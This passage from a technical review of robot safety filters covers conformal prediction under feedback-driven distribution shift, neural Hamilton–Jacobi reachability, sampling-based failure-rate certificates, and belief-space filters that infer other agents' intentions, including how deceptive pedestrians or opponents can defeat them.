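Dixit and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee. With a 5% target, the drone avoided the frisbee whenever the planner found a plan, and it flew about a third closer to it than with a planner that assumed Gaussian errors. But the planner found a plan in only 81% of the 1,000 runs, compared with 98% for the Gaussian planner. They attribute this to sudden jumps in the size of the regions and suggest adding a backup controller. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same adaptive regions to build shields while the agent operates.

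### When people react to the robot

The rank argument behind conformal prediction requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, as independent draws from one distribution are. This means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Successive moments of a single trajectory are not exchangeable, so methods with a fixed calibration set count each recorded trajectory as one case. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) points out this lack of exchangeability before applying the adaptive rule to neural safety filters.

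When people react to the robot, exchangeability fails, and collecting more data does not restore it. Suppose the designer records people in the corridor while the robot uses the worst-case filter and brakes at gaps below 7 metres. Most people see it slow down and stay where they are, so the errors are small and the radius comes out at 0.8 metres. With that radius, the robot drives at full speed until the gap is 4.8 metres. Some people now jump aside or hurry past, and the recordings include nobody who faced a robot driving this way. Lindemann and colleagues argue that their premise holds approximately for a car that drives conservatively enough not to disturb pedestrians, but the purpose of a forecast is to let the car drive less conservatively.

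Another agent that is learning breaks exchangeability even if it ignores the robot, because each training update changes its policy and makes earlier recordings out of date. The robot's own learning causes the same problem indirectly, because each new task policy puts other agents in situations that the calibration data may not contain.

### Recalibrating until the behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, studied the distribution shift caused by the robot's own margins. They begin with a robot that plans without a margin and use its trajectories to calibrate a radius. Then they run the robot with that radius, collect new trajectories and recalibrate. They repeat this until the radius stops changing, which means it fits the behaviour it causes.

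The process converges if the feedback is weak enough. Let $L_{\text{CP}}$ limit how much the radius can change when the distribution of trajectories changes, and let $L_{\text{MPC}}$ limit how much the trajectories can change when the radius changes. Binny and Dixit measure the distance between two distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. They prove that if

$$L_{\text{MPC}} \cdot L_{\text{CP}} < 1,$$

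each round shrinks the distance between any two starting distributions, so the process approaches a single fixed point wherever it begins. Mathematicians call this a contraction.

For example, suppose the 95% error is 1.2 metres when the robot's safety radius is zero, and falls by half a metre for every metre of radius because people have less reason to swerve. If the radius starts at zero and is reset each time to the latest error, it goes to 1.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.825 metres, and settles at 0.8. If people react more strongly, the error might start at 2 metres and fall by 1.5 for every metre of radius. A radius of 0.8 metres still produces an error of 0.8 metres, but a radius of 0.9 leads to 0.65, 1.03 and 0.46, and the swings keep growing. Moving only halfway to each new value would make this process converge too. Binny and Dixit use such a smoothing step, though in most of their experiments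 the radius moved 80% or 90% of the way.

They argue that $L_{\text{CP}}$ is at most 1 under mild conditions, and that $L_{\text{MPC}}$ is finite if the planner's solution varies smoothly with the radius. Whether the product is below 1 depends on how strongly the other agents react, which the designer would have to measure. The condition fails if people respond abruptly, for instance by ignoring the robot until it comes within 5 metres and then suddenly moving out of the way.

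In the simulations, vehicles started on a circle and had to cross to roughly the opposite side. Only one vehicle used regions in the two-vehicle runs, but all of them did in the three-vehicle runs, so every recalibration there changed how all three behaved. "Missed" is the share of forecasts for which the true position fell outside the region. A run counts as a success if the robot reaches its goal within 30 seconds and there are no collisions.

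| Vehicles | Method | Missed | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (target 15%) | no regions | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| | one-off calibration | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| | repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three (target 10%) | no regions | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | one-off calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
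| | repeated calibration and retraining | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, one-off calibration made the regions so large that the robot sometimes got stuck and failed to reach its goal, though it never collided. Repeated calibration with a retrained predictor raised the success rate to 97.0% but led to a few collisions.

With three vehicles, the same one-off procedure made the regions far too small, so they missed 40.4% of positions against a target of 10%. A designer therefore cannot know in advance whether ignoring reactions will make the regions too large or too small. Collisions remained much rarer than misses, because a vehicle outside its region is dangerous only if another vehicle is close by.

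With three vehicles, repeated calibration without retraining met the stopping rule after four rounds. When Binny and Dixit let it continue, the regions began to swing back and forth, which a designer who stopped at round four would not have seen. The regions swung more with less smoothing. Binny and Dixit conclude that the fixed point is unstable, as in the corridor example with strong reactions. The contraction condition probably did not hold, because it would have ruled out this instability.

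### A guarantee after every update

The guarantee by Binny and Dixit applies once the process has converged, and the robot has to drive among other agents to get there. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues provide one for every round. They assume a known limit $\beta$ on how much other agents' trajectories can change when the robot changes its controls. If $q_j$ is the error radius measured under the current plan $\pi_j$, the next radius must satisfy

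$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta \,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert.$$

The extra term covers the strongest reaction the new plan could provoke. A large change of plan needs a large margin, so the robot has to become less cautious in small steps. When the measured radius is smaller than the current one, the next radius is $r_{j+1} = (q_j + \kappa r_j)/(1+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ combines $\beta$ with the planner's sensitivity to the radius. If the robot starts with a radius of 2 metres, measures 0.8 and has $\kappa = 0.5$, it may reduce the radius to 1.2 metres, and then to 0.93 if it measures 0.8 again.

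Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who backs away from it, with a predictor that ignored this reaction. The target was to cover 90% of trajectories. A radius calibrated once on pedestrians who did not react to the car covered almost none of them, and recalibrating without the extra term also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds. With the extra term, coverage stayed at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. In a second simulation, with five other drones, every method avoided all collisions. The researchers explain that those drones had learned to avoid collisions among themselves, so they barely reacted.

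The method requires an initial radius that is already safe and a value for $\beta$, the limit on how strongly a person can react to a change in the robot's driving. This limit is harder to look up than the maximum walking speed used in reachability analysis. Designers can estimate $\beta$ from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate. The limit also covers only reactions to the robot, so another agent that changes because of its own training can still violate it.

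*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to teams of robots that share information. It treats each mission as one calibration case because the errors of robots on the same mission depend on each other. It then adds an allowance for the changes that new margins cause across the team. This suits a team whose controllers the designer knows, but it does not make agents outside the team easier to predict.

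### Forecast regions and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes recalibration harder because the task policy keeps changing and the agent explores. In principle, the inequality by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues could cover a learning robot if each update changed its controls only slightly. But they prove it for plans fixed at the start of each episode, and each round in their car simulation used 1,000 runs.

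Hu's 2026 drone filter uses the regions in part of its training. The task policy, which comes from reinforcement learning, stays frozen while the fallback policy trains with the same safety check that the filter applies in flight. This training covers a wide range of limits on obstacle acceleration, so the fallback can handle whatever limit the filter later infers. The fallback first imitates manoeuvres that pass the check, then learns to increase its safety margin, make progress towards the goal and reach a safe place sooner.

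The learned fallback helped much more when the obstacles did not give way. In a crowd that avoided a stopped drone, the unfiltered policy completed 95.5% of its flights and had 39 collisions. A fixed worst-case limit prevented every collision but reduced completion to 83.1%. Calibrated limits restored completion to about 95% with no collisions, and a learned fallback did little better than braking. In traffic that did not yield, the drone had to reach a refuge outside the lanes. With calibrated limits, it completed 38.5% of flights using the braking fallback and 75.7% using the learned one, again without a collision.

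In that traffic, at least one obstacle left its region in 17% of the plans that the filter had approved. The drone usually replanned before this mattered, and a miss affected only about 0.09% of the steps it actually flew. Some obstacles accelerated faster than even the worst-case limit of 1 m/s², so Hu describes the absence of collisions as a statistical outcome and makes no unconditional guarantee.

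## Do reachability guarantees survive in high-dimensional systems?

Reachability guarantees usually survive only in a weaker form in high-dimensional systems. A neural network can approximate the safety value function for robots with dozens of state variables, whereas computing it on a grid takes too much memory at about six. But the approximation contains errors, and nobody can yet check every state of a large system for them. Engineers can instead measure how often the safety filter fails, but only for the situations and opponents they test.

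### Replacing the grid with a network

A network calculates the value from a state, so the memory it needs depends on how complicated the value function is. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) use DeepReach, a program that trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation directly. Reinforcement learning uses simulated steps instead. After each step, it moves the old state's value towards the smaller of the present margin and the new state's value.

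This update can get stuck. Suppose a robot has stopped 3 metres from a wall. Its margin will always be 3, so the true value is 3. But the Isaacs equation for this state is $V = \min\{3, V\}$, which also holds for $V = -5$, so the update would never correct a network that starts at −5.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe the standard remedy, which dates from 2019 and adds a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With a disturbance included, the equation becomes

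$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max_u \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the wrong value of −5 becomes $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times (-5) = -4.2$ after one update. The error shrinks from 8 to 7.2, and each further update removes a tenth of the remaining error. The update is therefore a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting point.

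The discount gives less weight to later dangers, so the solution is too optimistic. In the corridor, a robot at 4 m/s with a gap of $D$ metres has a true value of $D - 4$, but its discounted value is $D - 2.5\gamma - 1.5\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the safe set appears to start at a gap of 3.47 metres instead of 4. At 3.5 metres, even a perfectly trained network would label the robot safe, although the person could force a collision. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the boundary moves to 3.95 metres, but each update removes only 1% of the error. Programs usually raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training.

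Chen and colleagues separate accuracy from stability. Their update follows a recorded trajectory for a random number of steps and takes the worst margin along it. It includes the network's estimate at the last step only with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. On a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, this update located the boundary of the safe set more accurately than the one-step update. However, the method evaluates one fixed policy without searching for the best action or the worst disturbance. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) instead uses a discounted update designed to leave the reachable set unchanged.

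### Training an opponent

In a large system, a program can't try every action against every disturbance to find the maximum and minimum in the equation. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains two networks against each other in simulation. One chooses the robot's action and the other chooses the disturbance. A third network, the critic, estimates the resulting safety value $Q(x,u,d)$. The robot's network learns to raise this estimate and the disturbance network to lower it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies this kind of training to a game between two robots, with 62 observed variables and 12 action variables.

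The critic may give a positive value to a state whose true value is negative, so the learned safe set can contain unsafe states. The trained opponent introduces a second error. If $\pi_d(x,u)$ is the disturbance it chooses, then

$$Q\big(x,u,\pi_d(x,u)\big) \;\ge\; \min_d Q(x,u,d).$$

An opponent that fails to find the worst attack can therefore only make an action look safer than it is. Suppose the disturbance network in the corridor example has learned to make the person approach at 1 m/s. With a gap of 6 metres, the robot could hold its speed for another step and still stop with half a metre to spare. If the person walks at 2 m/s, the same decision can end in a collision.

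*MAGICS* (2024) proves that a version of this training converges, but only to a local solution. Small changes to the disturbance network would not make its attack more harmful, but a completely different attack might do more harm.

Oh and colleagues trained such networks for a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An opponent could push the robot with up to 50 newtons, in any direction and anywhere on the torso. They trained this opponent further against policies saved from several training runs, because an opponent trained against a single policy may miss the weaknesses of other actions that a filter allows. In 50 trials against this opponent, the robot stayed safe 16% of the time without a filter, 38% with a filter that switched to the fallback at the last moment, and 100% with one that used the value function as a control barrier function. They explain that late switching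 amplifies the network's errors because it leaves the fallback no room to recover.

### From 10 dimensions to a racing car

When the robot's and the disturbance's policy networks learn at once, each has to adapt to an opponent that keeps changing. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that avoids this for systems whose motion depends linearly on each control and disturbance. In continuous time, the best and worst moves in such systems lie at the limits, such as full throttle or full braking. The method simulates one step with each input at its upper and lower limit and compares the values of the resulting states. The policy networks then learn to imitate the better choice for the robot and the worse one for the disturbance. This doesn't require the slope of the value function,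 which networks often represent badly.

The program also trains backwards in time. At the end of the period the value equals the margin, so it is known exactly. The program first learns the value over a short window just before the end, checks the result against simulated runs, freezes it, and then moves to the preceding window.

Feng and colleagues compared their method with adversarial reinforcement learning and with DeepReachMPC, a later version of DeepReach. Lower figures are better in the last two rows.

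| Benchmark | Measure | Feng and colleagues | DeepReachMPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars at a bottleneck, 10 dimensions | successful runs | 99.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Quadrotor flying through a gate, 13 dimensions | successful runs | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Publisher–subscriber network, 40 dimensions | bad states accepted | 2.3% | 2.6% | 23.3% |
| Publisher–subscriber network, 80 dimensions | bad states accepted | 2.1% | 2.1% | 25.6% |

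The quadrotor figures are low because most random starting states lead to failure under any controller. Even so, the reinforcement learning baseline labelled 68% of the states safe, and its own policy failed from every state in the test. At 80 dimensions, the new method only matched DeepReachMPC. That benchmark also splits into simple parts, which is how the researchers know the correct answer. The two cars have to coordinate, so their result is little evidence of how the method would handle a hostile driver.

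For a simulated racing car, the network received a bird's-eye image of 128 by 128 pixels, more than 16,000 inputs, along with the car's speed and other measurements. Feng and colleagues trained it on 20 tracks in about an hour, then tested it on those tracks and three new ones. In 50 trials of 40 seconds each, the car had no collisions with the filter on either set of tracks, at average speeds above 9 m/s. Without the filter, a badly tuned planner crashed in 56% of trials on the training tracks and 48% on the new ones.

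They then adapted the network to a small physical car on an unfamiliar track. The filtered car completed 10 laps without a collision at an average of 1.07 m/s, while the unfiltered car collided three times in its first lap. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position because its own sensor was too slow at higher speeds. The obstacles in both tests were the edges of the track, and the disturbances represented sideways drift and weakened controls, so neither test involved another driver.

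### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

Feng and colleagues also measured how much of each learned safe set they could certify, using a test by Lin and Bansal. The test draws $N$ states independently from the set that the network labels safe and simulates the fallback policy from each. If $k$ of these runs fail, the designer looks for a failure rate $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

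Then, with confidence $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the set is unsafe.

To see why, suppose the fallback fails from a fraction $p$ of the states. Each run fails independently with probability $p$, so the number of failures is binomial. The sum, with $p$ in place of $\varepsilon$, is the probability of $k$ or fewer failures, which falls as $p$ rises. If $p$ were larger than $\varepsilon$, that probability would therefore be at most $\beta$. The fraction of states from which every policy fails is at most $p$, so the bound applies to it too.

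With no failures, the condition reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$, the same rule that sets the number of simulations in the shield by Bastani and colleagues. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.001$,

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.001^{1/1000} \approx 0.0069,$$

or about 0.7%. A single failure would raise this to 0.92%. To certify a rate of 0.01% at the same confidence, the designer needs about 69,000 runs without a failure. The 50 safe runs of the four-legged robot show, at 95% confidence, only that it fails less than 5.8% of the time against that opponent.

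Lin and Bansal tried the test on three simulated cars with nine state variables in total. An earlier test allowed no failures, so a few bad states forced the designer to discard much of the safe set. Allowing some failures lowered the certified safety from 99.999% to 99.974% but made the certified set about 45% larger. Lin and Bansal also proved that conformal prediction gives the same bound.

The bound depends on how the designer samples the states. Suppose the robot in the corridor always starts at 4 m/s, with gaps sampled evenly between 4 and 20 metres. A failure rate of 0.69% could mean the fallback fails from every gap between 4 and 4.11 metres. A switching filter hands control to the fallback close to this boundary, so a robot with a reckless task policy could need the fallback in the states where it fails. The designer can get a more relevant figure by testing the complete system,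 including the task policy, from realistic starting states.

The bound also depends on the opponent. Lin and Bansal model their cars without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. If the runs include a trained opponent, the certificate applies only to that opponent, and more runs cannot reveal attacks that the opponent never makes.

### Adjusting when the fallback takes over

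If a network tends to overestimate safety, the filter can switch to the fallback earlier. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) compared the network's predicted values with those its fallback achieved from 10,000 simulated states. They then subtracted the conformal quantile of the overestimates from every prediction. The fallback takes over when the corrected value is zero or less.

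Tabbara and colleagues trained five networks, identical except for their random starting weights, for a car that overtakes one vehicle and avoids another coming towards it. The other vehicles kept a constant speed. In 50 trials, the unfiltered car crashed or left the road 46% of the time. With a single network as the filter, the rate ranged from 2% to 22%, depending on the network. The network with the 22% rate had the largest allowance, so it handed control to its fallback earliest. They suggest that the fallback then had to act in states unlike those in its training, which would explain why handing over earlier made the car less safe.

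An ensemble of all five networks had a violation rate of 4%. At each step, it used the fallback of the network with the highest corrected value. This limits the harm from a poor fallback, but the task policy's action passes if any one network rates it safe, so one overconfident network can let a dangerous action through. The new thresholds change which states the car visits, so the calibration no longer strictly applies. Tabbara and colleagues therefore run a sampling test on the complete controller. Two failures in 50 runs would show only that the failure rate is below about 12%, at 95% confidence.

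In April 2026, Huriot and colleagues presented a filter that adjusts its allowance during operation, using the same adaptive rule as the drone planner by Dixit and colleagues. The error is the difference between the predicted safety value and one calculated from the next observation. They tested the filter on a simulated car that drives towards goals using camera images. The figures are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

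| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| none | 287 | 5.9 |
| fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| adaptive, 50% target error rate | 54 | 1.0 |
| adaptive, 10% target error rate | 20 | 0.8 |

A step counts as "unsafe" here if its learned safety value is low, even if no collision occurs. The adaptive filter clearly kept these values higher, but the same network both made the decisions and scored the results. The adaptive rule limits only the long-run share of prediction errors and does not show that the fallback is safe.

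### Checks that still cover the worst case

For a small network, a solver can search every state and action for a mistake. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) check two conditions in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*. Whenever the network approves an action, the current state must be outside the failure set, and the next state must have another action that the network approves. If both conditions hold everywhere, a robot that has taken one approved action can keep taking approved actions forever without failing.

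Li and colleagues use a network in which each neuron is either off or passes its input on, so linear formulas with yes-or-no variables can describe the whole network for the solver. To keep the problem manageable, they use two small branches, one for the state and one for the state and action together, and multiply their outputs. When the solver finds a counterexample, they retrain the network on it. Across four tasks, a standard network ended up with no verified safe set, while the new design kept one in every task, at 67% to 90% of its size before the final verification. But the networks had only 2,560 parameters and three to six input dimensions, and the systems had no disturbances.

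Hsu and colleagues leave the network unverified and, as in model predictive shielding, check before each action that the fallback would still work. The check uses forward reachable sets that cover every permitted disturbance. In a simulated race car with five state variables, it prevented every failure against the worst disturbance computed on a grid. The learned policy sometimes failed without it.

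This check requires a model to compute the reachable sets, but Oh and colleagues treated their robot's simulator as a black box, and Feng and colleagues treated the racing images the same way. For systems like these, a sampling test replaces the worst-case guarantee with a statistical one, which holds for the distribution of starting states and the opponent used in the test.

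## Can a robot safely relax the worst case by inferring what others intend?

A robot can relax the worst case by inferring what another agent intends, but its safety is guaranteed only if that agent never makes a move the robot has ruled out. The method uses the same game as reachability analysis, in which the other agent always picks the most harmful move available, but it rules out moves as the robot learns what kind of agent it is facing. Some agents have a reason to make the moves that the robot has ruled out.

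### Beliefs in the planner, worst case in the shield

*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021), an early version, used beliefs about the other driver's intentions only for planning. In its example, an automated car tries to overtake a distracted driver. The shield guarded against everything the driver could do. The planner estimated which lane the driver intended to use and how this estimate might change. It could then predict when the shield would force an emergency manoeuvre that hurt performance, and choose a path that avoided it. In simulations with human drivers whose movements came from recordings of real traffic, the car performed at least 16% better on average than with a planner that didn't anticipate the shield.

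A wrong belief could delay this car but could not cause a collision, because beliefs did not affect what the shield allowed. For the same reason, the shield remained as cautious as before.

### Letting the belief limit the other agent

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, put the belief into the shield itself, which makes it a belief-space safety filter. The designer lists the types of agent that the robot might meet, such as pedestrians and Segway riders, or people with different destinations. For each type $\theta$, the designer also specifies the set $D_\theta(x)$ of moves that such an agent can make in state $x$. The robot's belief $b(\theta)$ is the probability it gives to each type. When the robot sees the agent make a move $d$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

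$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(d \mid x,\theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(d \mid x,\theta')\, b(\theta')}.$$

The filter guards only against types whose probability is at least a cut-off $\varepsilon_\theta$. The moves it allows for are therefore

$$\hat D(x,b) = \bigcup_{\theta:\; b(\theta)\,\ge\,\varepsilon_\theta} D_\theta(x),$$

and the safety value function depends on the belief as well as the physical state:

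$$V(x,b) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u}\, \min_{d \,\in\, \hat D(x,b)} V\big(f(x,u,d),\, b'\big) \Big\}.$$

This is the Isaacs equation with two changes. The other agent chooses from $\hat D(x,b)$ instead of a fixed set, and each move changes the robot's belief as well as the physical state. The most harmful move may therefore be one that does no damage now but misleads the robot. The analysis also accounts for types that fall below the cut-off and later return. With a cut-off of zero, the filter never drops a type and guards against the full worst case.

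### The corridor with two types of person

Suppose the person in the corridor is either a slow type, who approaches at up to 1 m/s, or a fast type, who approaches at up to 2 m/s. The robot starts with even odds on the two types and a cut-off of 5%. In any half-second, the slow type is four times as likely as the fast type to approach at 1 m/s or less. After one such observation, the probability of the fast type is 20%. After two it is 5.9%, and after three it is $1/(1+4^3) \approx 1.5\%$.

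The robot then drops the fast type. A slow person covers at most 1.5 metres, instead of 3, in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop after holding its speed for one more step. The gap the robot needs to continue therefore falls from 7 metres to 5.5.

### Planning for what the robot will learn

Many earlier methods also used beliefs but held them fixed when assessing safety, as if the robot would never learn anything more. This makes the robot too cautious while several types are still possible. In the simulated road crossing by Hu and colleagues, a pedestrian can move up or down the screen at up to 2 m/s, while a Segway rider can move down at up to 8 m/s but cannot move up. With a fixed belief, the car must guard against someone who moves up at 2 m/s and then down at 8 m/s, which neither type can do. In the belief-space game, moving up shows that the person is a pedestrian, and the car can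 plan in advance to use that information.

The car can also act to make the person reveal their type. In one simulated run, the person alternated between the two types' movements for 4.4 seconds to hide which type they were. The car then turned left, and the person moved up to block it, which showed that they were a pedestrian. A pedestrian could not come back down quickly enough to cause a collision, so the car turned right and passed in front. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) similarly identifies states in which the person's next action best distinguishes between possible goals.

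Once a type has dropped below the cut-off, freezing the belief can make the calculated safe distance too short. Suppose a person in the corridor could walk at 1 m/s in a hurried way that favours the fast type by 4 to 1. One such step would raise the probability of that type from 1.5% to 5.9%, and the person could then walk at 2 m/s while the robot brakes. The belief-space calculation gives the 6.5 metres the robot needs to be safe against this, but with the belief frozen at 1.5%, it would still give 5.5 metres.

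### A premise about inference

Hu and colleagues prove that a robot which starts with $V(x,b) \ge 0$ can stay safe if the other agent's true move always lies in $\hat D(x,b)$, a premise they call the inference hypothesis. The hypothesis requires the robot to give enough probability to a suitable type before the agent moves, because learning from the move itself may be too late. An agent is still physically able to violate the hypothesis, for example when a person whom the robot has classified as slow hurries.

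The robot may infer a person's type too late to benefit. In the corridor, three observations take 1.5 seconds, during which the gap can shrink by 7.5 metres even if the person is slow. If someone approaching at 1 m/s is less than 13 metres away when the robot first sees them, the robot therefore has to brake before it can use the smaller gap. Braking early delays the robot but is safe, because the robot guards against the fast type until it has enough evidence.

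A biased starting belief is more dangerous. If the robot initially gives the fast type a probability of only 1%, it guards against an approach at 1 m/s from the start. Suppose the person approaches at 2 m/s and each observation now favours the fast type by 4 to 1. The probability of the fast type rises to 3.9% after one observation and 13.9% after two, so it takes one second to pass the cut-off, during which the gap shrinks by 6 metres.

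Designers can calculate how long inference may take. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) computes the shortest and longest times a robot needs to tell two types of people apart, and recommends that the robot guard only against likely movements after the longest time has passed. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) ask which starting estimates guarantee that the robot learns a person's preferences in a finite number of observations. But if a person can keep every observation ambiguous, there is no upper limit on how long inference takes.

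Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the types on the designer's list, so a type missing from the list gets none. If someone runs at 5 m/s, the robot becomes almost certain that they are the fast type and still assumes they won't exceed 2 m/s.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the robot estimate how well its model of a person fits that person's behaviour. The model gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ scores how well the action serves the person's assumed goal. With a high $\beta$, the robot expects the person to head straight for the goal, while at zero it considers every action equally likely. If a person swerves around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about, its estimate of $\beta$ falls and its predictions spread out, but they still cover only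 actions that the model contains. In the paper's example, the modelled person either stood still or walked at about 1 m/s, so even at $\beta = 0$ the robot would not predict that someone might run.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) present a more recent version in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. It estimates the goal and $\beta$ together and allows for people who change their minds. It runs on a graphics processor and makes predictions 125 times a second. In real-world experiments, their robot moved safely among several people. The system offers no worst-case guarantee, because one of its planners only adds a large penalty when the predicted probability of a collision reaches 10%.

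The designer of a belief-space filter could add a type that can do anything physically possible. If the cut-off for dropping that type is zero, the filter never drops it and is as cautious as before. With a higher cut-off, the robot can wrongly rule out a runner.

**Deception.** An opponent can mislead the robot by behaving ambiguously. As long as the person in the corridor keeps the robot's estimated probability of the fast type above 5%, the robot needs a gap of 7 metres to continue. This slows the robot down, but the guarantee still holds.

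Pretending to be slow is more dangerous. A fast person approaches slowly for three observations, so the robot rules out the possibility that the person is fast. At a gap of 5.5 metres, the robot holds its speed and the person starts walking at 2 m/s. By the next decision, the gap is 2.5 metres. The robot brakes as hard as it can, but they collide half a second later, with the robot still moving at 2 m/s.

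Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, found that an evader can gain from the same trick. In their game, a fast pursuer with a limited turning circle chases a slower evader. The pursuer assumes that the evader's top speed is the highest speed seen so far. In their example, the evader started at two thirds of its top speed and sped up later, which delayed its capture from 17 to 20 seconds. From some other starting positions, the evader only lost distance by using the trick, because the pursuer would have made the same turn anyway.

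In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Milzman and Maity (2026) study a broader class of games in which one player hides its type. They prove that any equilibrium consists of a concealment phase, in which both types act alike, followed by a phase in which the other player knows the type. Either phase can have zero length. In their chase example, the evader did best by hiding its type for part of the game. During concealment, no number of observations changes the pursuer's belief about the evader's type.

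A pedestrian can cause the same problem without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone who strolls for a few seconds and then remembers they have a train to catch looks slow until they start to hurry.

### What happens when the premise fails

Hu and colleagues deliberately violated the premise in a five-dimensional version of the road crossing, which is small enough to solve accurately on a grid. The cut-off was 20%, but in half of the tests the opponent also made moves that belonged only to types with a probability as low as 5%. The team ran 1,000 simulations per setting.

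| The robot guards against | Failures, premise holds | Failures, premise broken | Average time, premise holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| the most likely type only | 11.0% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| types above the cut-off, with frozen beliefs | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| all types | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |
| types above the cut-off, with changing beliefs | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |

The belief-space filter was as safe as the full worst-case filter and took about a quarter less time, as long as the premise held. When the premise did not hold, only the filter that guarded against all types prevented every failure.

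The full simulation has 18 dimensions. Seven describe the car and the person, and the other eleven represent the car's beliefs about two types of road user and nine possible destinations. At this size the filter relies on neural networks, so the proof no longer applies. Haimin Hu reported in June 2026 that the belief-space filter kept 94.3% of 1,000 runs safe against a trained opponent, compared with 77.7% for a filter that used only the physical state. The opponent had learned to keep the car's belief close to even odds. The belief-space filter completed 99.8% of runs and the physical-state filter completed 37.6%, counting any run that did not time out after 10 seconds as complete.

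Both filters were learned approximations, and the worst-case filter never failed in the smaller problem, where the researchers could compute it accurately. The results therefore do not show that guarding against the worst case is less safe in principle.

The safe rates also match those in *Deception Game* for an opponent that the simulator forced to obey the premise. When Hu and colleagues removed this restriction, the belief-space filter failed in 36.4% of runs and the physical-only filter in 8.1%. The physical-only filter was impractical, since about 84% of its runs ended in a failure or a time-out. Still, a designer who expects a hostile opponent can't assume that the belief-space filter is safer.

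### Certifying only where inference works

Hu then certified the belief-space filter with the sampling test by Lin and Bansal, which uses simulated runs to bound the failure rate. The filter failed in 438 of 20,000 runs from the learned safe set. The test therefore certified a safety rate of 97.34% with 99.999% confidence. The opponent moved outside the inferred limit in 475 runs, and the filter failed in 338 of them. It failed in 100 of the other 19,525 runs, so wrong inference caused most of the failures.

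Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting state and belief, whether the opponent would stay inside the inferred limit for the whole run. The states that pass this check and belong to the learned safe set form the trusted inference region. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states. The filter failed in 107 of 20,000 new runs from the trusted region, and the certified safety rate rose to 99.21%. Inference was wrong in 101 of these failures, so the classifier had missed some difficult cases.

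Both tests use the same filter. The certificate improves because the robot does not use the filter where inference is likely to fail. Outside the trusted region, an assisted car could return control to its driver, or the robot could switch to a more cautious filter certified for that state. The basic procedure checks only at the start of an encounter, so the robot won't detect if inference becomes unreliable later. Hu suggests repeating the check when an encounter lasts longer than the 10 seconds covered by the certificate.

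A designer could instead require a larger safety value at the start. Without the classifier, raising the required value from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified rate from 97.34% to 98.7%. But this also excludes starting states where inference works well, and it rejected many more starting states than the trusted region did for the same certified rate.

As with any sampling test, the certificate holds only for the opponent policy used in the runs. Another opponent could mislead the robot starting from states that the classifier accepts. The certificate also holds only if the filter's actions don't change the distribution of encounters, which is doubtful when people react to the robot.

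Hu acknowledges that this is not a worst-case guarantee, but argues that a highly exploitative opponent is still a useful test because it tends to create dangerous situations, so a less aggressive one should cause no more failures. The earlier experiments in *Deception Game* partly support this. Simulated people who walked towards a goal with some randomness caused failures in 0.5% of runs, compared with 5.7% for the trained opponent that obeyed the premise. But the opponent that was free to break the premise caused failures in 36.4% of runs, so a certificate against one strong opponent may be little evidence of safety against a stronger one.

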